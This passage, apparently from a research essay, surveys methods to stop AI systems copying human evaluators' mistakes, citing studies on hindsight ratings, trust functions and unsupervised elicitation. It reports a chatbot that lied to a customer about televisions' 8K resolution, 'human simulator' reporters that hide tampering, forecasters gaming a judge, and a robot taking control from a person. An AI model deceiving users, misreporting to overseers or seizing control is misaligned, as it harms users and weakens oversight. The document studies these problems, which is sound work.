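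This advice protects Ruth's coffee, but it also preserves her mistakes, because a robot whose model has enough features can explain any repeated mistake as a preference. If one of the features is "on the motorway on a Friday", the robot will keep driving her into the traffic even if she only wants to arrive early.

Mindermann and Armstrong point to the opposite danger. If a robot should sometimes disobey an irrational person to serve her preferences, the robot that serves her preferences best would take control away from her altogether.

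### Assuming what mistakes look like

People work out what others want all the time, and they often reach the same conclusions. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people must share "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about goals and rationality that they didn't get from observation alone. One reply to their result is to give machines similar assumptions.

For example, Ruth's app could tell her the travel times on a Friday morning. If she switches to the back road, she was probably misjudging the traffic, and if she still takes the motorway, she probably has another reason. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* likewise suggests experiments that change people's circumstances. But the app has to assume that Ruth believes the travel times and responds to them sensibly. Without some assumption of this kind, it can't tell whether her response reflects a mistake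 or her aims.

Shah and colleagues tested how much such assumptions matter. They simulated people, some with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, looking for rewards in a grid of squares. They then trained a neural network to learn both how these people planned and what rewards they wanted. One version started from the assumption that people plan almost perfectly and adjusted it to fit their behaviour, while another started without that assumption.

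| For simulated people who planned perfectly | With the assumption | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of their moves on new grids | 63.6% | 72.4% |
| Share of the possible reward earned by pursuing the goals it inferred | 88.5% | 2.6% |

The version without the assumption predicted people better but was almost useless as a guide to what they wanted. The version with the assumption earned 86.4% of the possible reward, averaged over all the simulated people, including the biased ones. Treating everyone as noisily rational earned 79.7%, and treating everyone as perfect earned 67.0%. So a roughly correct assumption, adjusted to fit the evidence, worked better than a fixed one. Shah and colleagues still call their findings mixed, because neural networks planned imprecisely. For people who planned perfectly, an exact planning program earned 98.1%.

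*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it, so that the network learns to infer rewards from behaviour without being given a description of people's mistakes. It came close to the best possible score on Shah and colleagues' test, and it could learn from very poor demonstrations of robot tasks. But people have to behave the same way when the network is in use as they did in the training examples. Someone also has to know what the people in those examples wanted, which is easy for a robot task and hard for most decisions in life.

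A wrong model of mistakes can be worse than a vague one. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof that, when actions can vary continuously, a tiny error in the model can produce a very large error in the inferred rewards. Recent models are more realistic, but each still covers only part of human error. *More Than Irrational* (2025), for instance, attributes irrational behaviour to imperfect memory. It assumes that both the person and the observer know how the environment works, and the memory model it tested is, by its own account, probably too simple for sophisticated agents.

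### Asking people about their mistakes

Ruth could also tell the app, "I thought the motorway was quicker." Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes a hopeful version of this idea. If people label a few examples of biases and preferences, an AI might learn the difference well enough to make sense of psychology papers, novels and everything else written on the subject.

Less hopefully, the AI might treat all this writing as more behaviour to predict. It could predict that Ruth will take the motorway and that she will call it a mistake, without using her statement as information about her aims. Armstrong worries that a few labels won't be enough if biases and preferences are too entangled. An AI might sort the labelled examples correctly and get everything else wrong, and greater intelligence wouldn't help if the categories were unclear.

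In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. Someone who spends an evening on her phone may wish she hadn't, and the gap between her behaviour and her judgment is evidence of a bias. This comparison should reduce the number of labels an AI needs, but it can't detect a mistake that affects both behaviour and judgment. Ruth takes the motorway on Fridays and approves of taking it because of the same false belief.

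People's views about their own mistakes can also change. Mindermann and Armstrong mention a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also affect what people say they value. A statement like Ruth's is still good evidence, especially about a simple fact such as traffic, but such statements are weaker evidence when a person's judgment of her own choice depends on who asked her last.

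### What language models know about bias

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about human error, so they may already have learned many of the assumptions that Mindermann and Armstrong say are necessary. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) use this knowledge to correct for cognitive bias in the human preferences that developers train chatbots on.

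A famous problem illustrates one of the biases they consider. People read that Linda is a bright, outspoken former philosophy student who cares about discrimination. Most then say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Horter and colleagues ask a language model to estimate the probability D that a bias affected a particular preference. They then give that preference a reliability of

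1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D)))

where t is a threshold and k controls how sharply reliability falls around it. If t is 0.5 and k is 10, a preference with an 80% chance of bias gets a reliability of about 0.05, and one with a 20% chance gets about 0.95. The model judges the answer a person chose, not just the question, so someone who avoids the trap in the Linda problem still counts almost fully.

In the main experiments, the training data favoured the biased answer three times out of four. Chatbots trained with the adjustment were significantly less likely to prefer biased answers than chatbots trained without it, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But the biased preferences were simulated, and came from questions designed to bring out known biases. Real annotators make mistakes that psychologists have not described, and a language model might not recognise those.

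The method also needed help from people, because the language model's judgments were backwards for some types of bias. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each type to find and reverse these errors. This is encouraging for Armstrong's hopeful scenario, since a few labels were enough to make the model's knowledge usable. It is also a small, real case of the reversal problem, because the model had learned to tell two things apart but needed people to identify which was which.

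## Changing what is scored

The argument that an agent will copy its principal's mistakes rests on five premises, so making any one of them false would block the argument. Two remedies discussed earlier work this way. An integrity contract asks a worker to report his evidence separately from his guess at the manager's opinion, and the confidence loss rewards a student model partly for sticking to its own answers. Developers can also replace the principal's answers with something else, remove the bad ones, tell the agent how good they are, or use none at all.

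### Waiting to see what happens

The simplest remedy is to make premise 1 false, so that the reward no longer depends only on agreement with the principal. Suppose a senior estate agent values every house beside a railway line 10% too low. If her firm scores a trainee on how closely his valuations match hers, he will learn to undervalue those houses too. Copying her mistake would lower his score if the firm instead compared his valuations with the houses' eventual sale prices.

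An outcome score can use the same formula as an agreement score. If we apply the log score to the outcome of an event instead of the principal's answer, the agent expects the highest score when it reports how likely it thinks the event is.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained the language model Qwen3-32B in this way on questions about the news. For each question, the model saw only articles published before a certain date and gave a probability that some later event would happen. The outcomes were already available when training began, so the researchers didn't have to wait for them, but the events were too recent for the model to know about. The model made four attempts at each question, and training reinforced those with above-average log scores.

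After training on 5,120 questions, the model forecast the answers to 293 others that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. Its average squared error, known as the Brier score, fell from 0.247 to 0.179. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so the model was hardly better than that before training. A model from the same family that was seven times as large but hadn't had this training scored 0.211. The method builds on earlier work by Turtel and others. According to *FutureWorld* (2026), they trained a smaller model on more than 110,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, which made it substantially more accurate.

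Someone still has to decide what happened, and Turtel and colleagues used another language model, which read later articles and judged whether each event had occurred. They argue that its errors only add noise because it never sees the forecasts. That is true of random errors but not of predictable ones. If the judge always counted the announcement of a merger as its completion, the forecaster would score best by predicting announcements. The judge would then be a principal whose mistake the forecaster is rewarded for reproducing, although it would be better informed than most principals because it has read about what happened next.

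Training on outcome scores can also cause problems when every outcome is correct. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that long training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, probably a sign that the model is no longer searching and reasoning properly. An event either happens or doesn't, so a model that sees the same questions often enough can memorise the results instead of learning to weigh evidence. Developers can reduce the problem by stopping training early.

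An outcome is a poor standard if the principal's mistake helps to bring it about. Suppose a house by the railway is worth £300,000, but the senior estate agent advertises it for £270,000 and it quickly sells for £275,000, partly because of the low asking price. A trainee who valued it at £300,000 appears to be £25,000 out, while one who copied the senior agent's valuation appears to be only £5,000 out.

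### Checking by machine

In some subjects, work can be scored without waiting for an outcome. A mathematician can write a theorem in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker can confirm that each step of a proposed proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. An agent that earns a point for every proof the checker accepts loses nothing by proving a theorem the mathematician wrongly believes is false, because her opinion doesn't affect the score.

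Her mistakes in stating the question can still affect what is rewarded. If she leaves a condition out of the formal statement, the agent earns its point by proving something she didn't intend, and the checker can't detect the difference. Programs that check other kinds of answer have their own faults, like the grading program that gave zero for a correct formula for the tension in a rope.

The bigger limitation is that most questions have no such check. Turtel and colleagues point out that training on automatic checks works only for a narrow class of problems, which is why they turned to forecasting. But neither method would help an exam board decide how many marks an essay deserves.

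### Judging with hindsight

If the principal has to judge, she may judge better after seeing the results. Waiting until then leaves her opinion in the score but weakens premise 2, that she makes mistakes on some of the questions. For example, the radiologist who mistakes children's growth plates for broken bones could label her X-rays after seeing the more detailed scans.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested the use of hindsight ratings to train shopping chatbots. A customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks the chatbot about three options. Only the chatbot can see all the products' features. In the usual training, the customer rates the conversation as soon as it ends. In the new method, a language model first simulates what the customer would buy and whether it would meet the requirement, and the customer then rates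 the conversation. In the main experiments, the same language model also played the customers during training.

These ratings are a form of approval, because the customer hears from the chatbot before judging it. The chatbot can therefore raise its rating by misleading the customer as well as by anticipating her mistakes. One chatbot trained on immediate ratings told a customer that two of the televisions had 8K resolution when none did, while the chatbot trained with hindsight told the truth.

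The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. They scored the benefit to each customer as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the required feature. If the product was suitable, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
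| Customers' rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Their rating after learning whether the product was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings were slightly higher for the chatbot that left its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing.

Simulated hindsight can protect against persuasion even when the simulation is inaccurate. The simulator doesn't use the chatbot's sales talk to work out what happens, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating. But the chatbot could still learn to copy the simulator's predictable mistakes. If the simulator wrongly predicted that cheap televisions break within a year, the chatbot would get better ratings by steering people towards expensive ones.

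The experiment covered purchases whose quality is easy to establish, and it used small models that are now old. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences pass through many stages. The outcome of a career choice or a new law would be much harder to simulate.

### Keeping mistakes out of the answer key

If developers will never observe an outcome, they can try to keep the principal's mistakes out of the score. The SmartVault's owners could give their labellers better evidence, but a reporter could then simulate a better-informed human. Christiano and colleagues make four further proposals, which deal only with labelling mistakes and which they did not test.

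One way to change the scoring is to penalise an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong. The developers generate an alternative answer, and the reporter loses a point only if its own answer is unambiguously worse. Suppose that among 10,000 labels, people make 100 mistakes that the reporter could foresee, but are confident in only 10 of them. A truthful reporter would score 100 points below one that simulates humans under an ordinary agreement score, but only 10 points below it under the more forgiving score. If training otherwise favours the truthful reporter by the equivalent of 20 points, it wins only under the more forgiving score.

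The forgiving score is hard to apply to probabilities. If a reporter gives the diamond a 10% chance of staying in the vault and it stays, nobody can say that 90% would have been unambiguously better. Christiano and colleagues think developers could avoid this problem by having the model produce many definite answers and counting them. A more serious weakness is that people are often confident and wrong. Someone who has never doubted that heavy objects fall faster would still mark the correct answer as unambiguously worse.

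Their second proposal is meant for cases where people are confident but wrong. Developers would train an AI critic to point out how a person's judgment might be mistaken. If the critic mentions the reflection on the camera lens, the person may decide that she can't tell whether the pedestal is empty, and the developers can leave that case out. Christiano and colleagues expect such criticism to be relatively easy for an AI that can predict both the truth and what people will think. A critic that raises too many doubts causes developers to discard usable labels, but it doesn't add wrong ones unless it persuades people to give them.

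Developers could also use fewer labels, because a smaller set is less likely to contain a mistake. But the methods that help a reporter learn from few labels may favour the human simulator. For example, a reporter learns faster if it can reuse parts of the predictor, and the human simulator could reuse the predictor's model of how people think, if it has a good one. Christiano and colleagues suspect that an honest reporter will need a lot of data anyway, because it has to be complicated in the hardest cases.

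The last proposal is to recheck the most influential labels. Checking a billion labels with extreme care would be too expensive, but a few of them may determine whether training produces a truthful reporter or a human simulator. Developers could set aside some situations in which the two would disagree, estimate which training examples most influence the reporter's answers there, and carefully relabel those examples or drop them.

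This should work when a few mistakes stand out against a large number of good labels. It would work badly for the estate agent who undervalues every house by the railway, because her mistakes form a regular pattern and none looks out of place. It also works only if training favours the truthful reporter once the mistakes are gone, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that.

If Christiano and colleagues had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many reporters on different people's labels and reject a plan if any reporter reported tampering. They would also hide some of the labelling data from the predictor, so that it couldn't reliably infer what the human evaluators were able to notice. Hiding the data weakens premise 3, that the agent can foresee the principal's mistakes, in much the same way as a manager keeping her opinion from her staff.

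### Learning which answers to trust

A developer who has some correct answers can use them to learn when the principal is reliable. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) does this for weak-to-strong training. It adds a small network that estimates the probability that an answer is correct from the supervisor's internal activations as the supervisor finishes that answer. The student then trains only on the answers with the highest estimates. This weakens premise 2, because the principal still makes mistakes but the student trains on few of them.

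The researchers train the network on questions with known answers, then apply it to other questions. In the quiz experiments, 98% of the answers it selected were correct, although the supervisors were right only about half the time. The table shows results for three of the largest students, with the same number of training examples in each column.

| Task and student | Supervisor's answers to randomly chosen questions | Supervisor's most trusted answers | Correct answers |
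|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz questions, OLMo2-13B | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

Filtering helped all three, but it brought only two of them close to the result of training on correct answers, or above it.

A student could learn more from a weak supervisor than from the answer key for at least two reasons. The filter selects easier puzzles, which seem to help smaller students, and the key is sometimes wrong. The supervisor's move differed from the official solution in about 5% of the selected chess puzzles, and when the researchers analysed these cases with the chess program Stockfish, the supervisor's move was often stronger. Replacing those moves with the official ones made the students slightly worse. An agreement score based on the official solutions would have penalised the stronger moves.

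Developers also have to decide how much trust is enough. Uzunoğlu and colleagues check a small sample of labels and compute an upper estimate of the error rate among those above a given level of trust:

observed error rate + √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of checked labels above that level and δ is the accepted chance that the true rate is higher. If 2% of 300 labels are wrong and δ is 5%, the upper estimate is about 9%. With only 100 labels it would be about 14%, so a cautious developer who wanted at most 10% would have to check more labels or demand more trust. In their demonstration with a 10% limit, the rule kept 16% of the labels.

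The method needs correct answers to similar questions, and it works less well when the format changes, such as from quizzes to chess. The method will miss a supervisor's mistake if its activations look the same as when the supervisor is right. The researchers haven't tried the method on human labels, and a human principal has no activations that a developer can easily read. A version for people would have to rely on other signs, such as response time, which may be less informative.

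### Telling the agent whose judgment it is matching

Another remedy leaves the principal's mistakes in the training data and labels them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) adds a description of the evaluator to every training prompt. The agent learns to satisfy a biased evaluator when the prompt describes one. After training, the developers describe an ideal evaluator in the prompt instead. This contradicts premise 5, that the agent follows the same policy on questions that nobody checks.

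The quirky models already answered differently for Alice and for Bob, but they had trained on correct answers for Alice. Here the developers hope the agent can work out what a better evaluator would reward without having encountered one in training.

In the arithmetic test, a user gives an answer to a one-digit addition problem and the model says whether it is correct. A number s, between 0.5 and 1.5 in training, represents how easily the evaluator falls for a wrong answer. The rewards are:

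| | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| The user is right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| The user is wrong | s | 1 |

When the user is wrong, agreeing earns more reward than disagreeing if s is above 1 and less if s is below 1. If s averages 1 and the model can't infer its value, both earn the same reward on average. If the model is also uncertain about the sum, agreeing earns more. Training without the descriptions therefore gives the model no incentive to stop agreeing.

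The model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrongly agreed with users 47.4% of the time before training. The rate was 47.9% after ordinary training and 47.6% with randomly shuffled descriptions. It fell to 21.6% with accurate descriptions in training and a test prompt describing an evaluator who never falls for wrong answers. Accuracy rose to 73.8%, compared with 51.5% for ordinary training.

These are averages over nine runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. Six runs improved greatly, but in the other three the model kept agreeing. If those three stayed near the original rate, the other six must have averaged about 10%. A developer who ran the method once would have had a one in three chance of getting little from it.

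The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because training included many cases where s was below 1 and correcting the user already earned the most reward. The model only had to extend that pattern to a stricter evaluator. If a principal always makes a certain mistake, the training data will contain no cases in which correcting that mistake earns the most reward.

Harris and colleagues came closer to that situation when they trained Llama 3.1 8B only on slanted political articles, each labeled as strongly or moderately progressive or conservative. They then asked the model for unbiased writing. An AI grader rated 64.8% of the results as even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without labels. But the original model scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels recovered less than half of the drop. The training data also contained opposite slants, which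 may have helped the model find the middle, and the data would contain no such opposites if all principals made a mistake in the same direction.

Developers have to know what mistakes a principal makes before they can describe them. The agent must also take "an ideal evaluator" to mean one who knows the truth. If it takes the phrase to mean a very careful person instead, it would reproduce the mistakes that person still makes.

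### Doing without the principal's answers

The most radical remedy removes the principal's answers altogether. Language models already contain a great deal of knowledge about subjects such as arithmetic and truthfulness, so developers may only need to bring it out. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues have a model label a set of questions and then train on its own labels. This makes premise 1 false, because there is no principal's answer to agree with.

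Their method searches for labels that fit together. It hides each label in turn and asks how likely the model would be to guess it from all the others. The score for a complete set of labels is

α × (the sum of the log probabilities of the labels) − (the number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two parts. Without the second part, the search can settle on calling every statement true, which makes each label easy to guess.

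Suppose the model has labelled "5 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 4 = 7" as true and now comes to "5 + 5 = 10". The two claims about 5 + 5 can't both be true. Keeping the old label and marking "5 + 5 = 10" as false avoids a contradiction, but the three labels make little sense together. If the model instead relabels "5 + 5 = 8" as false and marks "5 + 5 = 10" as true, all three labels follow from ordinary arithmetic and are easy to predict from one another. The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and improves the set one label at a time. It sometimes accepts a change that makes the set worse, so that it doesn't get stuck.

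Models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on the correct ones, both on mathematics problems and on TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions. The TruthfulQA result is more relevant to copied mistakes, because a method that only recovered common beliefs would have done badly there. With a smaller model, the labels were moderately worse than the correct ones.

The method also beat human labels in a test of which chatbot replies are more helpful and harmless. The human training labels came from one person per example, and the researchers measured success by agreement with the majority of four people. The result therefore shows that the method avoided individual annotators' mistakes, but not whether it avoided mistakes that most annotators share, because the majority's labels would contain them too.

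A task with an independent right answer is a better test of whether a model can outperform people. Wen and colleagues took pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which one the man wrote. Five human annotators were right 60% of the time and the model 80%, as good as a model trained on the true answers. They stress that they chose the task only because models were already much better at it than people.

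They also trained a chatbot without any human preference labels. It won 60% of comparisons with a chatbot trained on human labels, although the judge was another AI model built to score chatbot replies.

The method can find only ideas that already stand out to the model. The researchers imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model to judge which of two poems was better. As they had expected, it did no better than chance, because it could not learn of this preference from the poems. So the method is no use for matters of taste, where the principal's answer is the right one. Even for matters of fact, people would have to check that the model had found the idea they meant.

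### When the consistent answer is wrong

A set of labels can be consistent and still be false. In the earlier example of 1,000 statements about physics, 100 are misleading. Labeling the statements by the facts gives one consistent set, and labeling them by what most people believe gives another, which differs only on the misleading statements. Someone who thinks that heavy balls fall faster will also deny that heavy and light balls fall together, so a search for contradictions won't find any.

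The method would then choose the set whose labels are easier to predict. Suppose the two sets score the same on the ordinary statements, but on the misleading ones the model gives each popular answer a probability of 90% and each true answer a probability of 80%, given the other answers in the same set. With natural logarithms, the popular beliefs score 100 × log 0.9 = −10.5 and the facts score 100 × log 0.8 = −22.3. The method would label all 100 misleading statements wrongly, although nobody had given it a wrong label or rewarded it for agreeing with people. The mistakes would come from human errors in the text that the model learned from.

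A model that understands physics well might find the facts easier to predict, and the TruthfulQA result suggests this can happen. But Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, list human beliefs among the patterns that could stand out more than the truth. When they tested related patterns on several methods that use no labels and one that trains only on easy questions, none of the methods was reliable.

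In one test, the methods had to pick the correct solution to a mathematics problem from a pair. When the prompt said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The character's opinion was apparently more prominent, so more of the methods followed it.

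Another test used political statements from a fact-checking website. When the prompt was about whether the statements were true, almost all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead. A developer would have received a consistent set of labels, but for political leaning rather than truth.

In the remaining tests, most methods were poor at recognising malicious computer commands when nearly all the examples they had learned from were safe. The exception was training on a separate set of easy questions, which worked well with a large model and poorly with a small one. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions as about mathematics. Combining several methods helped in some tests but didn't solve any of the problems.

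These results don't show that Wen and colleagues' method would fail the same way. To save computing power, Canavan and colleagues used a simpler method that earlier work had found about as accurate. They didn't test methods that retrain the whole model, and their models date from 2024. Still, the tests cover a wide enough range of methods to suggest that the good results on standard questions overstate how well these methods work.

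The failures would also be hard to notice in practice. Developers would most want such a method where nobody knows the right answers, for example to detect an AI that breaks the law in ways people would miss. Without those answers, they could not tell whether the method had followed a popular belief. Canavan and colleagues therefore recommend first testing each method on questions that contain the same traps but have known answers.
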